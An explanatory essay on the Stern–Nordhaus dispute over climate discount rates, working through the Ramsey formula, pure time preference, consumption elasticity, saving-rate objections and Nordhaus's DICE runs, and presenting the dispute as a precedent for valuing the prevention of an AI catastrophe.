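# The Stern–Nordhaus discounting dispute as a precedent for valuing AI catastrophe

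## What discounting does and what the two sides disputed

The Stern–Nordhaus dispute was a disagreement among economists, at its height in 2006 and 2007, about how much people alive now should spend to prevent climate damage that will fall mostly on people not yet born. Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called for large, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked on the economics of climate since the 1970s, called for modest cuts at first and deeper ones over the following decades. Their recommendations differed mostly because they used different discount rates. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an economist reduces the value of a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. Anyone who tries to put an economic value on preventing an AI catastrophe (human extinction, or a loss of comparable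 scale, caused by advanced AI) also has to choose a discount rate.

Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned the Stern Review in July 2005, according to Dialogue Earth's *A Stern warning on global warming*, and Stern's team released it on 30 October 2006. The main figures appear in Ackerman's *Debating Climate Economics* (2007), which was written for the campaign group Friends of the Earth and largely takes Stern's side. Stern's team estimated that, without new policies, warming would cost the world about 5% of its output counting only market losses, and about 11% including damage to health and the environment. Giving extra weight to the poor countries that would suffer most could raise the figure to 20%. Holding greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to the equivalent of 500 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide would avoid most of this loss at a cost of around 1% of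 output, so Stern advised starting at once.

Nordhaus recommended a "climate-policy ramp", in which controls on carbon begin gently and grow stricter. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, explains that on this view the world would do better in the meantime to invest in machinery, skills and the productive capacity of poor countries. Nordhaus and Stern both expected income per person to keep rising by about 1% to 2% a year, even if nobody restrained emissions. Dasgupta attributes Stern's conclusion to the values that Stern's team chose for two ethical parameters, rather than to new climate science, as press coverage in 2006 had suggested. He points out that the economist William Cline chose similar values in 1992, long before the newer science, and also recommended aggressive action.

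### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

Discounting converts future money into its present value. A saver who can lend £100 at 3% above inflation will have £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. The discount compounds over time. Arrow's lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) calculates what one unit of money due in fifty years is worth today: 0.61 at a rate of 1%, 0.14 at 4%, 0.08 at 5% and less than 0.01 at 10%. The United States government had used the 10% rate as official policy for twenty years. Arrow remarked that at that rate nobody would take much interest in cutting emissions unless someone predicted a catastrophe. He was also troubled by the drop in present value between 4% and 5%, because he doubted that any reasoning could tell those two rates apart.

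All of these rates apply to goods. The consumption discount rate (r) is the yearly rate at which future goods or money count for less. The separate rate for welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, is called the pure rate of time preference (ρ). It is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later.

The two rates, r and ρ, can differ a great deal. Suppose people a century from now will be several times richer than people today. An extra $100 would then benefit one of them less than it would benefit someone living now, so an economist can discount the $100 while caring equally about both people. In that case r is positive and ρ is zero. This argument does not carry over directly to welfare. A year of severe pain is not automatically milder because the sufferer is richer, and counting it for less only because it happens later requires a positive ρ.

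Arrow thought discounting for rising wealth was fairly uncontroversial. But economists had disagreed about pure time preference for most of the century, and he quoted several eminent ones who condemned it outright.

### The Ramsey formula

One equation connects the two rates. It bears the name of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who in 1928 worked out how much a nation ought to save. Dasgupta derives it in steps that need only a little algebra. (Notation varies in this literature: the Stern Review has δ where ρ stands here, and Nordhaus has α for the η introduced below.)

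Let c₀ be average consumption per person this year, c₁ next year's, and so on. Let U(c) be the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c. More consumption always adds to U, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Total welfare over time, W, is the sum of each year's utility, marked down at the rate ρ:

W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + U(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Now take one small unit of consumption away from people this year and ask how much more people must receive next year to leave W unchanged. The sacrifice costs U′(c₀), where U′ stands for the utility of one extra unit. Call the repayment 1 + r units. It brings (1 + r) × U′(c₁)/(1 + ρ). Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

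1 + r = (1 + ρ) × U′(c₀)/U′(c₁).

The fraction on the right compares the worth of an extra unit to people this year with its worth to people next year. To evaluate it, economists usually assume that U′(c) equals c raised to the power −η. The consumption elasticity (η) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If consumption per person grows at the rate g, the fraction becomes (1 + g) to the power η, so that

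1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, yields the Ramsey formula:

**r = ρ + ηg**

If one treats time as continuous instead of yearly, the formula is exact.

Its least familiar parameter is η. An extra dollar for someone with twice the consumption is worth half as much when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. At η = 1, a 1% increase in consumption is worth the same to everybody. Dasgupta tests intuitions about η with two people, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. At η = 2, halving the rich person's consumption is about as bad as taking 1% from the poor person. At η = 3, the equivalent loss for the rich person is 93%. A high η therefore expresses strong aversion to inequality. It also raises r as long as the future is richer than the present, because the people making the sacrifice today are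 then the poorer ones.

That effect depends on growth. If consumption is constant, g is zero and r equals ρ. If consumption shrinks, r can turn negative. With ρ at zero, η at 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, r is −2%, so a dollar of future benefit is worth more than a dollar today. Dasgupta reports that American friends find such examples unrealistic, and he reminds them that incomes fell in several African countries between 1970 and 2000. He argues that the discount rate for goods mixes "values" with "facts", because it needs an ethical judgement about ρ and η and a forecast of g.

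The derivation also requires the swap between this year and next to be marginal, meaning small enough to leave the path of the whole economy, and so the discount rate, unchanged. This is true of a single wind farm but not of human extinction.

### The two sets of numbers

Stern's team set ρ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. They set η at 1 and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4% a year. In his 2007 model, Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%. He chose ρ and η together so that the discount rate would match market returns on investment.

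With continuous compounding, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now has a present value of $1,000 × e^(−100r), where r is the discount rate. That is about $247 at Stern's rate and about $4 at Nordhaus's, so Stern would spend about 60 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss.

The factor of 60 is the product of a factor of about 4 from the difference in ρ and a factor of 15 from the difference in ηg. The second factor reflects how rich each side expected future people to be and how much each thought being richer should reduce the value of an extra dollar. On Stern's growth rate, people in a century will consume 3.7 times as much as people today, and with η at 1 an extra dollar is worth 27 cents to them. Pure time preference reduces that by only another tenth. On Nordhaus's figures they will consume 7.4 times as much, and with η at 2 the dollar is worth less than 2 cents before pure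 time preference is applied. His ρ then cuts that by 78%.

This does not fit well with the common description of the dispute as a quarrel over ρ, which suited Nordhaus's earlier work better. His 1994 book set ρ at 3% and η at 1, the same η as Stern. Dasgupta applies Stern's growth forecast to those older values, gets a discount rate of 4.3% against Stern's 1.4%, and finds a 17-fold gap in present value at 100 years, all of it due to ρ. By 2007 Nordhaus had halved ρ and doubled η. At 2% growth, this raised r only from 5% to 5.5%, so the discounting of goods changed little. But cutting ρ from 3% to 1.5% raised the weight on a unit of well-being a century away from 5% of a present one to 22%. Market returns can at best determine the sum r, not how much of it is ρ.

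Other economists and officials put different numbers into the same formula. Ackerman cites the Green Book, the British Treasury's handbook for appraising public projects. Its discount rate was well above the one in the Stern Review, which Brown had commissioned, although the Green Book's rate steps down for effects beyond the first few decades. Ackerman also reports Harvard economist Martin Weitzman's guess at the values most climate economists would accept. In his lecture, Arrow tentatively put ρ at 1%.

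| Source of the values | ρ | η | g | r | $1,000 in 100 years, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 |
| Cline, 1992 (with Stern's growth rate) | 0% | 1.5 | 1.3% | 1.95% | $142 |
| Green Book (without the later step-downs) | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $30 |
| Arrow | 1% | 1.5 | 2% | 4% | $18 |
| Nordhaus, 1994 (with Stern's growth rate) | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | $14 |
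| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4 |
| Weitzman's guess at the consensus | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2 |

### Prescriptive and descriptive rates

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about where a discount rate should come from. In what is usually called the prescriptive approach, the analyst chooses the rate from ethical principles, while in the descriptive approach the analyst chooses it to match observed returns on capital and savings. These labels are older than the Stern Review. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) credit them to a chapter that Arrow, Cline and four co-authors wrote for the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. IPCC (2007) kept both terms. Speaking in December 1995 as one of the chapter's lead authors, Arrow used "prescriptionist" and "descriptionist" for the two camps, though he preferred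 to call the prescriptive view "ethical".

Stern, who took the prescriptive approach, held that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about her, so he set ρ, the rate of pure time preference, near zero. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach. Money spent on cutting emissions could have been invested elsewhere, and he wanted climate policy to earn the same return as those other investments.

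The IPCC's 2001 report put prescriptive discount rates at around 2% to 3% after inflation and descriptive rates at 6% or more. Stern's 1.4% was below the prescriptive range, and Nordhaus's 5.5% was a little below the descriptive range.

The descriptive and prescriptive approaches are harder to separate than their names suggest. Describing how society discounts still requires deciding whose choices to include, how to measure them and how to combine them into one rate. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, treats these decisions as ethical judgements. A descriptive method also need not produce a high rate. Arrow noted that short-term US Treasury bills, among the safest assets available, returned an average of 1% a year above inflation between 1889 and 1978. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, counts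 five approaches where most economists count two, and argues that three of the five are to some degree compatible.

### Why the question returns for AI catastrophe

Climate damage in these models is mostly lost income spread over centuries, whereas an AI catastrophe would primarily be a loss of lives and might come soon. To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure summarises how people trade money against small risks, and is not meant as the price of a particular person's life.

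If the event is near, the Stern–Nordhaus dispute matters little to an analyst who counts only the deaths of people alive at the time. A loss ten years away keeps 87% of its value when discounted at 1.4% a year and 58% at 5.5%. The first value is about 1.5 times the second, compared with 60 times in the century-long example.

Extinction, however, also removes every later year of life, including those of people who would otherwise have been born. An analyst who counts those years has to weight each one, and discounting gives less weight to more distant years however soon the catastrophe comes. Arrow saw the same difficulty in rules that require nuclear waste to be safe for ten thousand years, which he said imply almost no discounting, since even a modest rate gives practically no weight to deaths beyond a few hundred years. If the analyst discounts at ρ alone, a year of life 300 years ahead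 counts for about 1% of a present one at Nordhaus's 1.5%, and for 74% at Stern's 0.1%. If population and well-being stay constant, the endless future then adds up to about 67 years' worth of present life at Nordhaus's rate and 1,000 years' worth at Stern's.

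## Stern's case for near-zero time preference

Stern's ρ of 0.1% a year rests on an ethical claim, that a person's welfare counts equally no matter when they are born, and on a guess about how likely humanity is to die out.

Stern's team wrote that a future generation, if it exists, has "the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one". Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, quote that line and trace it to impersonal consequentialism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, regardless of who receives it. On this theory, a year of good health in 2150 is worth as much as one now. Stern's team accepted only one reason for a positive rate of time preference (ρ), the possibility that nobody will be alive in 2150.

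### The argument from impartiality

Eminent economists had held this view for most of a century. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting future well-being "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". A. C. Pigou blamed a "defective telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". Stern's team cited Ramsey and Pigou, along with the more recent economists Robert Solow and Amartya Sen. Ramsey did not always follow his own rule. Beckerman and Hepburn report his remark that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing".

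Dasgupta, who agrees with Ramsey's conclusion, points out that the 1928 sentence only expresses a belief. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit gave an argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. Her death is as real to her as any death was in Cleopatra's time. Yet at a ρ of only 1% a year, one death then would have counted for as much as nearly 500 million deaths two thousand years later. Cowen and Parfit grant that distance in time often goes together with things that do matter, such as uncertainty or greater wealth, but they want analysts to allow for each directly because none grows at a fixed percentage a year. Stern's method roughly follows this advice, using ηg to account for greater wealth and ρ for the chance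 that there will be nobody to benefit.

Thomas Schelling, an economist sceptical of the whole framework, thought that Pigou and Ramsey had misdescribed the attitude they condemned. According to Beckerman and Hepburn, he observed that impatience is about one's own consumption. Someone who cares little about a stranger two hundred years from now may be selfish, but is not impatient. This point weakens Pigou and Ramsey's diagnosis of a mental defect, but it does not undermine Cowen and Parfit's argument, since they make no claim about psychology.

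Stern's team also appealed to how people feel about their children and grandchildren. If a grandson is born fifty years after his grandmother, a ρ of 1.5% makes his welfare at thirty count for 47% of hers at the same age. The figure is 22% at a ρ of 3% and 95% at Stern's 0.1%. Dasgupta similarly calculates that a ρ of 2%, which he describes as routine among economists, gives the next generation, 35 years on, half the weight of the present one, and he calls that difficult to justify.

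### Reading ρ as an extinction hazard

Suppose humanity faces the same small risk of extinction every year, however long it has already survived. Extinction then behaves like the first event in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at a constant average rate. If the rate is ρ, the probability that humanity survives for t years is e^(−ρt).

A planner who treats all generations alike and wants to maximize expected total welfare multiplies the welfare of each year t by e^(−ρt), the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it, and adds up the years. Here ρ is the extinction hazard, meaning the yearly probability that humanity ends given that it has survived so far. Discounting welfare at ρ gives the same sum, so each generation can plan as if survival were certain, provided it discounts future welfare at that rate. Dasgupta credits this equivalence to Menahem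 Yaari, who published it in 1965.

Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal reached the same formula from a different starting point. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed judging a society from the viewpoint of someone who did not know which place in it she would occupy. Dasgupta and Heal assumed that this person did not know her generation and was equally likely to belong to any of them, then added a constant hazard. She too would discount welfare at the hazard rate.

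Stern's team tabulated what different values of ρ imply about survival if one reads them this way. The same calculation gives:

| ρ, read as an extinction hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 60.7% | 200 years |
| 0.7% | 49.7% | 143 years |
| 1.0% | 36.8% | 100 years |
| 1.5% | 22.3% | 67 years |

Nordhaus did not defend his 1.5% purely as an allowance for extinction. Anyone who did would have to believe that humanity will probably not survive the century. The table is therefore a problem only for people who accept the impartiality argument and still want a ρ of 1% or more.

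There was very little evidence behind the 0.1%. Stern's team thought that a risk of almost 10% a century might be too high, because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted so long if past centuries had been equally dangerous. At that hazard, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200), which is effectively zero. Beckerman and Hepburn reply that the past is a poor guide, since for nearly all of it people had no means of destroying themselves. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Taken as a constant extinction hazard, this is about 0.7% a year. They call all such estimates "extraordinarily speculative" and add that Rees's figure does not strictly fit the formula, because some of the dangers he had in mind, including climate change, depend on what people do. Rees was also writing about the survival of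 civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying.

The choice of hazard affects the result. With Stern's values for η and growth, raising ρ to 0.7% lifts the discount rate for goods from 1.4% to 2.0% and cuts the present value of $1,000 of damage a century away from $247 to $135. An economist who accepts Stern's ethics but uses the higher hazard would therefore value the loss at a little over half of Stern's figure. The impartiality argument rules out discounting by date of birth, so the size of ρ depends on a forecast of extinction risk, which Stern's team had no real method for making. They also took that risk as fixed, an assumption that fails when policy can change it.

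### Special duties to one's own generation

Beckerman and Hepburn mainly object that Stern's team considered only one family of ethical theories. They propose agent-relative ethics, in which a person's duties depend partly on her own ties to the people affected. David Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children better than his nephews and his nephews better than strangers, and that people's sense of duty follows the same order. A parent may weigh her children's interests equally while giving less weight to other people's. Similarly, a decision maker for the whole world might weigh everyone now alive equally and give less weight to the unborn. On this view, the appeal to grandchildren supports Hume at least as well as Stern, because it relies on a special attachment that few people feel towards strangers in 2300.

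Beckerman and Hepburn also think agent-relative ethics is likely to be closer to public attitudes around the world. Stern's team appealed to common opinion too, when Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) replied to critics that most people would regard it as unethical to disregard the future beyond the next few decades. The two claims are compatible, since a person can favour her own generation without ignoring everyone after 2050.

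Beckerman and Hepburn do not claim to refute impartiality. They note that Hume warned against moving too quickly from what people do to what they ought to do, and that loyalty to one's own group has led to racism and other wrongs against outsiders. They also discuss an objection from John Roemer, who asks why justice should depend on people's preferences. A majority's preferences can license mistreating a minority, and future generations, who have no vote, are in a similar position. Dasgupta answers that agent-relative ethics guides people in their private lives, but that public officials should avoid such partiality when deciding about a shared problem like the climate. He adds that if a citizen remains unpersuaded that ρ should be near zero, her view should count as much as his, and analysts should test other values of ρ.

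Even if one accepts agent-relative ethics, it does not lead to a constant ρ of 1.5% or 3%. Arrow proposed that each generation give extra weight to its own welfare and equal weight to that of every later generation. Beckerman and Hepburn sketch a similar scheme, in which the weight falls for the next generation, falls again for the one after, and then stays at a small constant "to eternity". Under either scheme the discounting eventually stops, so people in the year 3000 count for as much as people in 2200. A constant rate of 1.5% would reduce the weight of people in 3000 almost to nothing. Hume's point about family ties can therefore justify favouring the present generation over the unborn, but not favouring people in 2200 over people in 3000.

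A more technical objection comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. He found that any continuous ranking of infinite sequences of welfare that always counts more welfare as better must favour earlier welfare to some degree. This rules out a ρ of exactly zero over an infinite future. As Dasgupta points out, it does not determine how large ρ must be, and Stern's 0.1% is consistent with it.

### The weak defence of η

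Dasgupta accepts a near-zero ρ but objects to Stern's value for the consumption elasticity, η. Stern's team set η at 1 on the basis of consumer behaviour, but ignored that behaviour when choosing ρ and turned to moral philosophers instead. Dasgupta calls this mixture "neither good economics nor good philosophy". He thinks that anyone who chooses ρ on ethical grounds should choose η the same way, and he suggests an η between 2 and 3 or even higher. In 1976 Stern himself had inferred an η of 2 from British income tax rates.

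Other economists' estimates of η did little to narrow the range. Christian Gollier, as Beckerman and Hepburn report, inferred values from 2 to 4 from the gambles people accept. David Pearce rejected the higher values because societies do not behave as if they cared that much about inequality. Schelling made the same point with foreign aid. Dasgupta puts average consumption in the rich world at about 20 times that in the poor world, so an extra dollar is worth 20 times as much to a poor person if η is 1, and 8,000 times as much if η is 3. Rich countries give away so little that even a factor of 20 looks too high. Dasgupta replies that rich countries have a particular duty to future victims of climate change because emissions from rich countries will have helped to cause the harm, whereas today's poverty has many causes they do not control.

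Part of the trouble is that the standard model uses one number, η, to measure aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive at the same time, and to inequality between generations. Beckerman and Hepburn argue that these attitudes are distinct, since a person may hate risk and care little about equality. A higher η favours waiting if descendants will be richer, but it also adds weight to the scenarios in which climate change leaves people poor, which favours acting now. Dasgupta's correction therefore weakens the case for early emissions cuts only to the extent that one is confident future people will be richer.

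### How much would Stern's values make people save?

Dasgupta tested whether η = 1 is reasonable by asking how much a society that believed in Stern's parameters should save. He used a very simple model economy in which annual output is a fixed 4% of wealth, and wealth includes skills, knowledge and natural resources as well as machines.

In the best plan for such an economy, the discount rate r must equal the 4% return. If r were lower, people could raise total welfare by saving more, and if it were higher, by saving less. Rearranging the Ramsey formula gives the growth rate of consumption in the best plan:

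g = (r − ρ)/η

Wealth has to grow at the same rate as consumption. Output is r times wealth and the amount people must add to wealth each year is g times wealth, so the share of output that they save is g/r, or

**saving share = (r − ρ)/(ηr)**

With ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, growth is 3.9% a year and the saving share is 97.5%, compared with about 15% in Britain at the time. People would live on a fortieth of what they produced so that their descendants a century later could consume almost 50 times as much as they did. Raising η to 2 lowers the saving share to about 49%. Raising it to 3 lowers the share to about 32%, which Dasgupta finds far more palatable, and lowers growth to 1.3%, the rate Stern's team expected for the world economy.

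The same formula gives the effect of raising ρ instead. The table's saving shares assume Dasgupta's 4% return, while its discount rates and present values use Stern's 1.3% growth forecast.

| ρ | η | Saving share in Dasgupta's model | Discount rate at 1.3% growth | $1,000 in 100 years, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% | 1.4% | $247 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 48.8% | 2.7% | $67 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% | 4.0% | $18 |
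| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% | 2.8% | $61 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31.3% | 4.1% | $17 |
| 3.0% | 1 | 25.0% | 4.3% | $14 |

Replacing Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's while keeping η at 1 still leaves people saving more than 60% of output. Reducing saving to a tolerable level through ρ alone requires a ρ of about 3%, at which a grandchild counts less than a quarter as much as her grandparent.

Dasgupta (2008) blames the absurd 97.5% saving rate on η and finds the philosophers' case for treating generations alike "hard to rebut". Some commentators misread the figure, including the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian think tank, which presented it as Dasgupta's demonstration that treating generations alike is ridiculous.

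Stern replied that the figure comes from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agrees, but says that in large climate models nobody can see which assumption produces which result. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong, quoted by Econlib, argued more specifically that "output" in Dasgupta's model includes every increase in wealth, much of which official statistics leave out, so its saving share is not comparable with Britain's 15%. DeLong still agreed that η was the real issue and thought Stern's team should have tried values from 1 to 5. He had also criticised the model for leaving out technical progress that happens without investment. Such progress would make descendants richer anyway, giving the present generation less reason to save for them. Dasgupta answers that his measure of wealth already includes knowledge, and that people have to invest to get more of it.

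Using a less artificial model economy, Nordhaus estimates that Stern's parameters would about double the saving rate if governments applied them to all investment. That is a serious discrepancy, but the resulting rate is far below Dasgupta's 97.5%, so Dasgupta's number is better evidence of the direction of the problem than of its size.

How much the discrepancy counts against Stern also depends on what the critic means by "too high". Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, separates Weitzman's descriptive complaint from Dasgupta's normative one. Weitzman objects that people do not save so much. Stern can accept this, since he never claimed that his ρ described anyone's behaviour. Dasgupta's complaint is harder for him to answer because it uses his own method. If fairness between generations is the standard, a plan that impoverishes the first generation to enrich later ones looks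 unfair.

Arrow's version of the saving objection does apply to ρ. He thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but found that this clashed with another strong intuition, that nobody may demand extreme sacrifices of any one generation. When ρ is very low, a tiny benefit that lasts forever can justify a large loss now. At 0.1%, a thousandth of a unit of welfare every year forever is worth one whole unit today. Nordhaus later used this feature in his example of a small "wrinkle" in the climate. Changing η does not alter the result, because the comparison is already in units of welfare. Arrow concluded that a generation may give its own welfare some priority, so he proposed extra weight for the present.

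### What happens when the parameters change

Stern's team responded to criticism of both ethical parameters, ρ and η, in a postscript to their report. The accompanying analysis, later published online as *Technical Annex to Postscript* (Stern, 2014), acknowledges that the team's damage estimates were higher than many others and that readers had rightly asked about the assumptions. The team had calculated welfare separately in many simulated futures because they held that a single discount rate fits only marginal changes. They repeated this for the postscript with higher values of ρ and η, and with damage that rises more steeply as the planet warms. Raising either parameter reduced the estimated loss, while steeper damage increased it. A critic who thought Stern gave too much weight to the future could therefore still arrive at a large loss by assuming steeper damage. Stern (2013) later complained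 in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* that many writers on discounting had paid too little attention to how large the damage might be.

Most objections to Stern's 1.4% discount rate are ultimately objections to η. An economist who keeps ρ at 0.1% but adopts Dasgupta's η of 3 discounts goods at 4.0%, close to the 4.3% that Nordhaus's 1994 parameters give on the same growth forecast. She can treat every generation alike and still prefer a gradual climate policy, provided she is sure that her descendants will be rich. Only the objections to ρ bear on the weight of a future year of life, because η affects only the weight of a future dollar. The strongest two objections to ρ are the poor evidence for the 0.1% hazard and Arrow's limit on what one generation must give up.

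## Nordhaus's case for market-calibrated rates

Nordhaus objected to Stern's consumption discount rate, r. He held that r must match the return people can earn on other investments, whatever values of ρ and η are used to derive it. He could therefore have accepted Stern's argument for treating generations alike and still rejected Stern's policy. He set out this case in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), less than three weeks after Stern's report came out, and extended it the following year in an article for the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

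Nordhaus agreed with Stern about the direction of policy. He called the report's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size" and praised its recommendation of a price on carbon emissions, which he thought most politicians avoided mentioning. They disagreed about how high that price should be and how soon.

### What else the money could do

Suppose a dollar spent on cutting emissions today prevents $100 of damage a century from now. At Stern's 1.4% discount rate, preventing that damage is worth about $25 today, so the project looks like an excellent investment. But a dollar invested elsewhere at 5.5%, with returns reinvested, grows to about $245 over the same century. People living then could bear the $100 of damage and still be $145 better off than if their ancestors had cut emissions.

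This opportunity-cost argument does not require anyone to care less about the future. Someone who sets ρ at zero and wants to do as much as possible for people in the next century should also prefer $245 to $100. Nordhaus's climate-policy ramp follows from the same reasoning. High-return investments, including research into low-carbon energy, come first, and as societies grow richer it becomes efficient to shift more investment into cutting emissions.

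The argument depends on market returns measuring what the money would earn for society. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* states that the interest rate reflects the return on the least rewarding investment available if the economy is competitive and has no uncertainty or taxes. Real economies have both uncertainty and taxes, so they don't meet these conditions.

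Broome (1994), in *Discounting the future*, finds the case for discounting "severely limited" even for goods bought and sold in markets. Some of what warming destroys has no market price, and some will become more expensive as it becomes scarcer. Stern argued that money set aside today would therefore buy much less environmental repair later. If the cost of repair rises 3% a year faster than other prices, a dollar invested today buys about $12 worth of repair in a century at today's relative prices, instead of $245 worth.

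### The fiscal experiment

Stern's policy appears to require people alive now to sacrifice for their descendants. In the 2007 article, Nordhaus tested whether the descendants would still gain without that sacrifice. He used DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), a computer model he had developed that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the resulting damage.

In the experiment, the government orders the deep early emissions cuts that Stern's discounting justifies. It also borrows money and transfers enough to people alive now to keep their consumption where it would have been without the policy. Since nobody consumes less, the labour and materials for cutting emissions have to come out of ordinary investment. Later generations inherit a cooler climate, but also the debt and a smaller stock of machinery, buildings and skills.

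Whether later generations gain depends on what each kind of investment earns. If $100 stays in ordinary capital for fifty years at 5.5%, it grows to about $1,560. If it goes into an emissions project that returns only 1.4%, it prevents about $200 of damage. Some emissions cuts are cheap enough to return more than 5.5%, and these make later generations richer. A policy based on a 1.4% rate also includes more expensive cuts that return 2% or 3%, and these make later generations poorer than they would be under a gentler policy. Nordhaus calculated that the stricter policy would leave them with less to consume than his own, even though it was motivated by concern for them.

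The result depends on holding present consumption fixed, so that every dollar a gentler policy saves is invested. In practice, people could spend it. In the $245 example, descendants break even only if people invest at least 41 cents of each dollar saved and every generation in between reinvests the returns. If people invested only 15 cents, roughly the share of output that Britain saved according to Dasgupta, their descendants would receive about $37 to cover $100 of damage. No institution exists to collect the money that the world saves by emitting freely and hold it for people in 2107.

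Hope and Newbery (2007), in *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon*, note that under Stern's parameters, society should discount future consumption at about 1.3% to 1.6% a year, while investments return perhaps 5% to 8%. A government that accepted Stern's rate and could invest freely would keep investing until the two rates met, so if they stay apart, something must be stopping it. An analyst who thinks the obstacle is permanent has a reason to favour climate spending, because the higher-return investments may not be available as a way to help people in a century. Nordhaus can answer that this doesn't explain why a society unwilling to save more for its descendants in general should start with a low-return project.

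Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, would not accept the exchange even if the transfers were reliable. He argues that cutting emissions mainly prevents the present generation from harming later ones, which is different from giving them a gift. Even if a country has no duty to send famine relief abroad, it may not cause a famine there for its own economic benefit. He compares climate policy to making a thief return stolen property, which redistributes wealth only if the starting point is who holds the property after the theft. Compensation also requires someone to be alive to receive it.

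### Who may choose the ethics

In the 2007 article Nordhaus accused Stern's team of "Government House" utilitarianism. The philosopher Bernard Williams had used the phrase for an outlook he associated with colonial administrators, in which an elite works out what is best for everyone and imposes it on people who do not share its principles. Stern's team had derived ρ from their own ethical convictions and used it to recommend policies for the whole world, which Nordhaus thought no planner had the authority to do.

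He also denied that ethics clearly supports Stern's parameters. His 2006 paper lists several alternatives. Each generation might owe the next only as much total capital as it inherited, which is compatible with many values of ρ. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls might try to make the poorest generation as well off as possible, which would mean more consumption today, since the present generation is probably the poorest. Someone mainly afraid of disaster might try to protect consumption on the riskiest path, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines, grain, oil and water. Nordhaus does not choose between these views. He lists them to show that they lead to very different climate policies.

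Governments also have to agree on a policy before it can work. Nordhaus expected each of them to compare the gains from a climate treaty with the actual returns on other investments. A finance ministry that turns down roads and hospitals returning 4% is unlikely to sign a treaty that returns 1.4%. Nordhaus presented the DICE economy as a description of how countries behave, and did not claim that the existing distribution of income was just.

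Stern's side replied that using market returns also means choosing whose values count. Dietz, Hepburn and Stern (2008), in *Economics, ethics and climate change*, point out that markets give more weight to people with more money, so the views of rich savers dominate any market-derived rate. Future generations do not trade, and futures markets extend only a few decades. Individual savers also have reasons for impatience that do not apply to humanity as a whole, because they may well die within thirty years and humanity probably will not.

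Tarsney discusses a related defence of time preference, which he attributes to Nordhaus among others, that officials in a democracy should follow the public's impatience. But people often regret their impatience, and they don't discount at a constant yearly rate. A person will plan to take a larger reward in thirteen months over a smaller one in twelve, then change her mind once the smaller one is close. A government that copied her would keep abandoning its long-term plans. Estimates of people's discount rates also vary enormously between studies and situations.

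His more basic objection is that the appeal to democracy is "a shell game". Even if officials must do whatever voters prefer, voters still have to decide what to prefer, and the arguments for and against a low ρ are then addressed to them.

Beckerman and Hepburn think market rates have limited moral significance, but they also warn against rates chosen by "elites or philosopher kings". Nordhaus's point about treaties is stronger than his point about authority. He is forecasting what governments will sign, and he is more likely to be right because the unborn are absent from the negotiations, but a correct forecast would not show that the resulting treaty is fair to them.

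### Three runs of the DICE-2007 model

To test how much of Stern's conclusion came from discounting, Nordhaus ran the 2007 version of DICE with three pairs of values for ρ and η. For each pair, the model calculates the carbon price that balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The prices below are for 2015, per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $35 per ton of carbon is about $9.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The column for r uses the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + ηg, where g is consumption growth of 2% a year.

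| Run | ρ | η | r at 2% growth | Carbon price in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard values | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 |
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $360 |
| Stern's ρ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | $36 |

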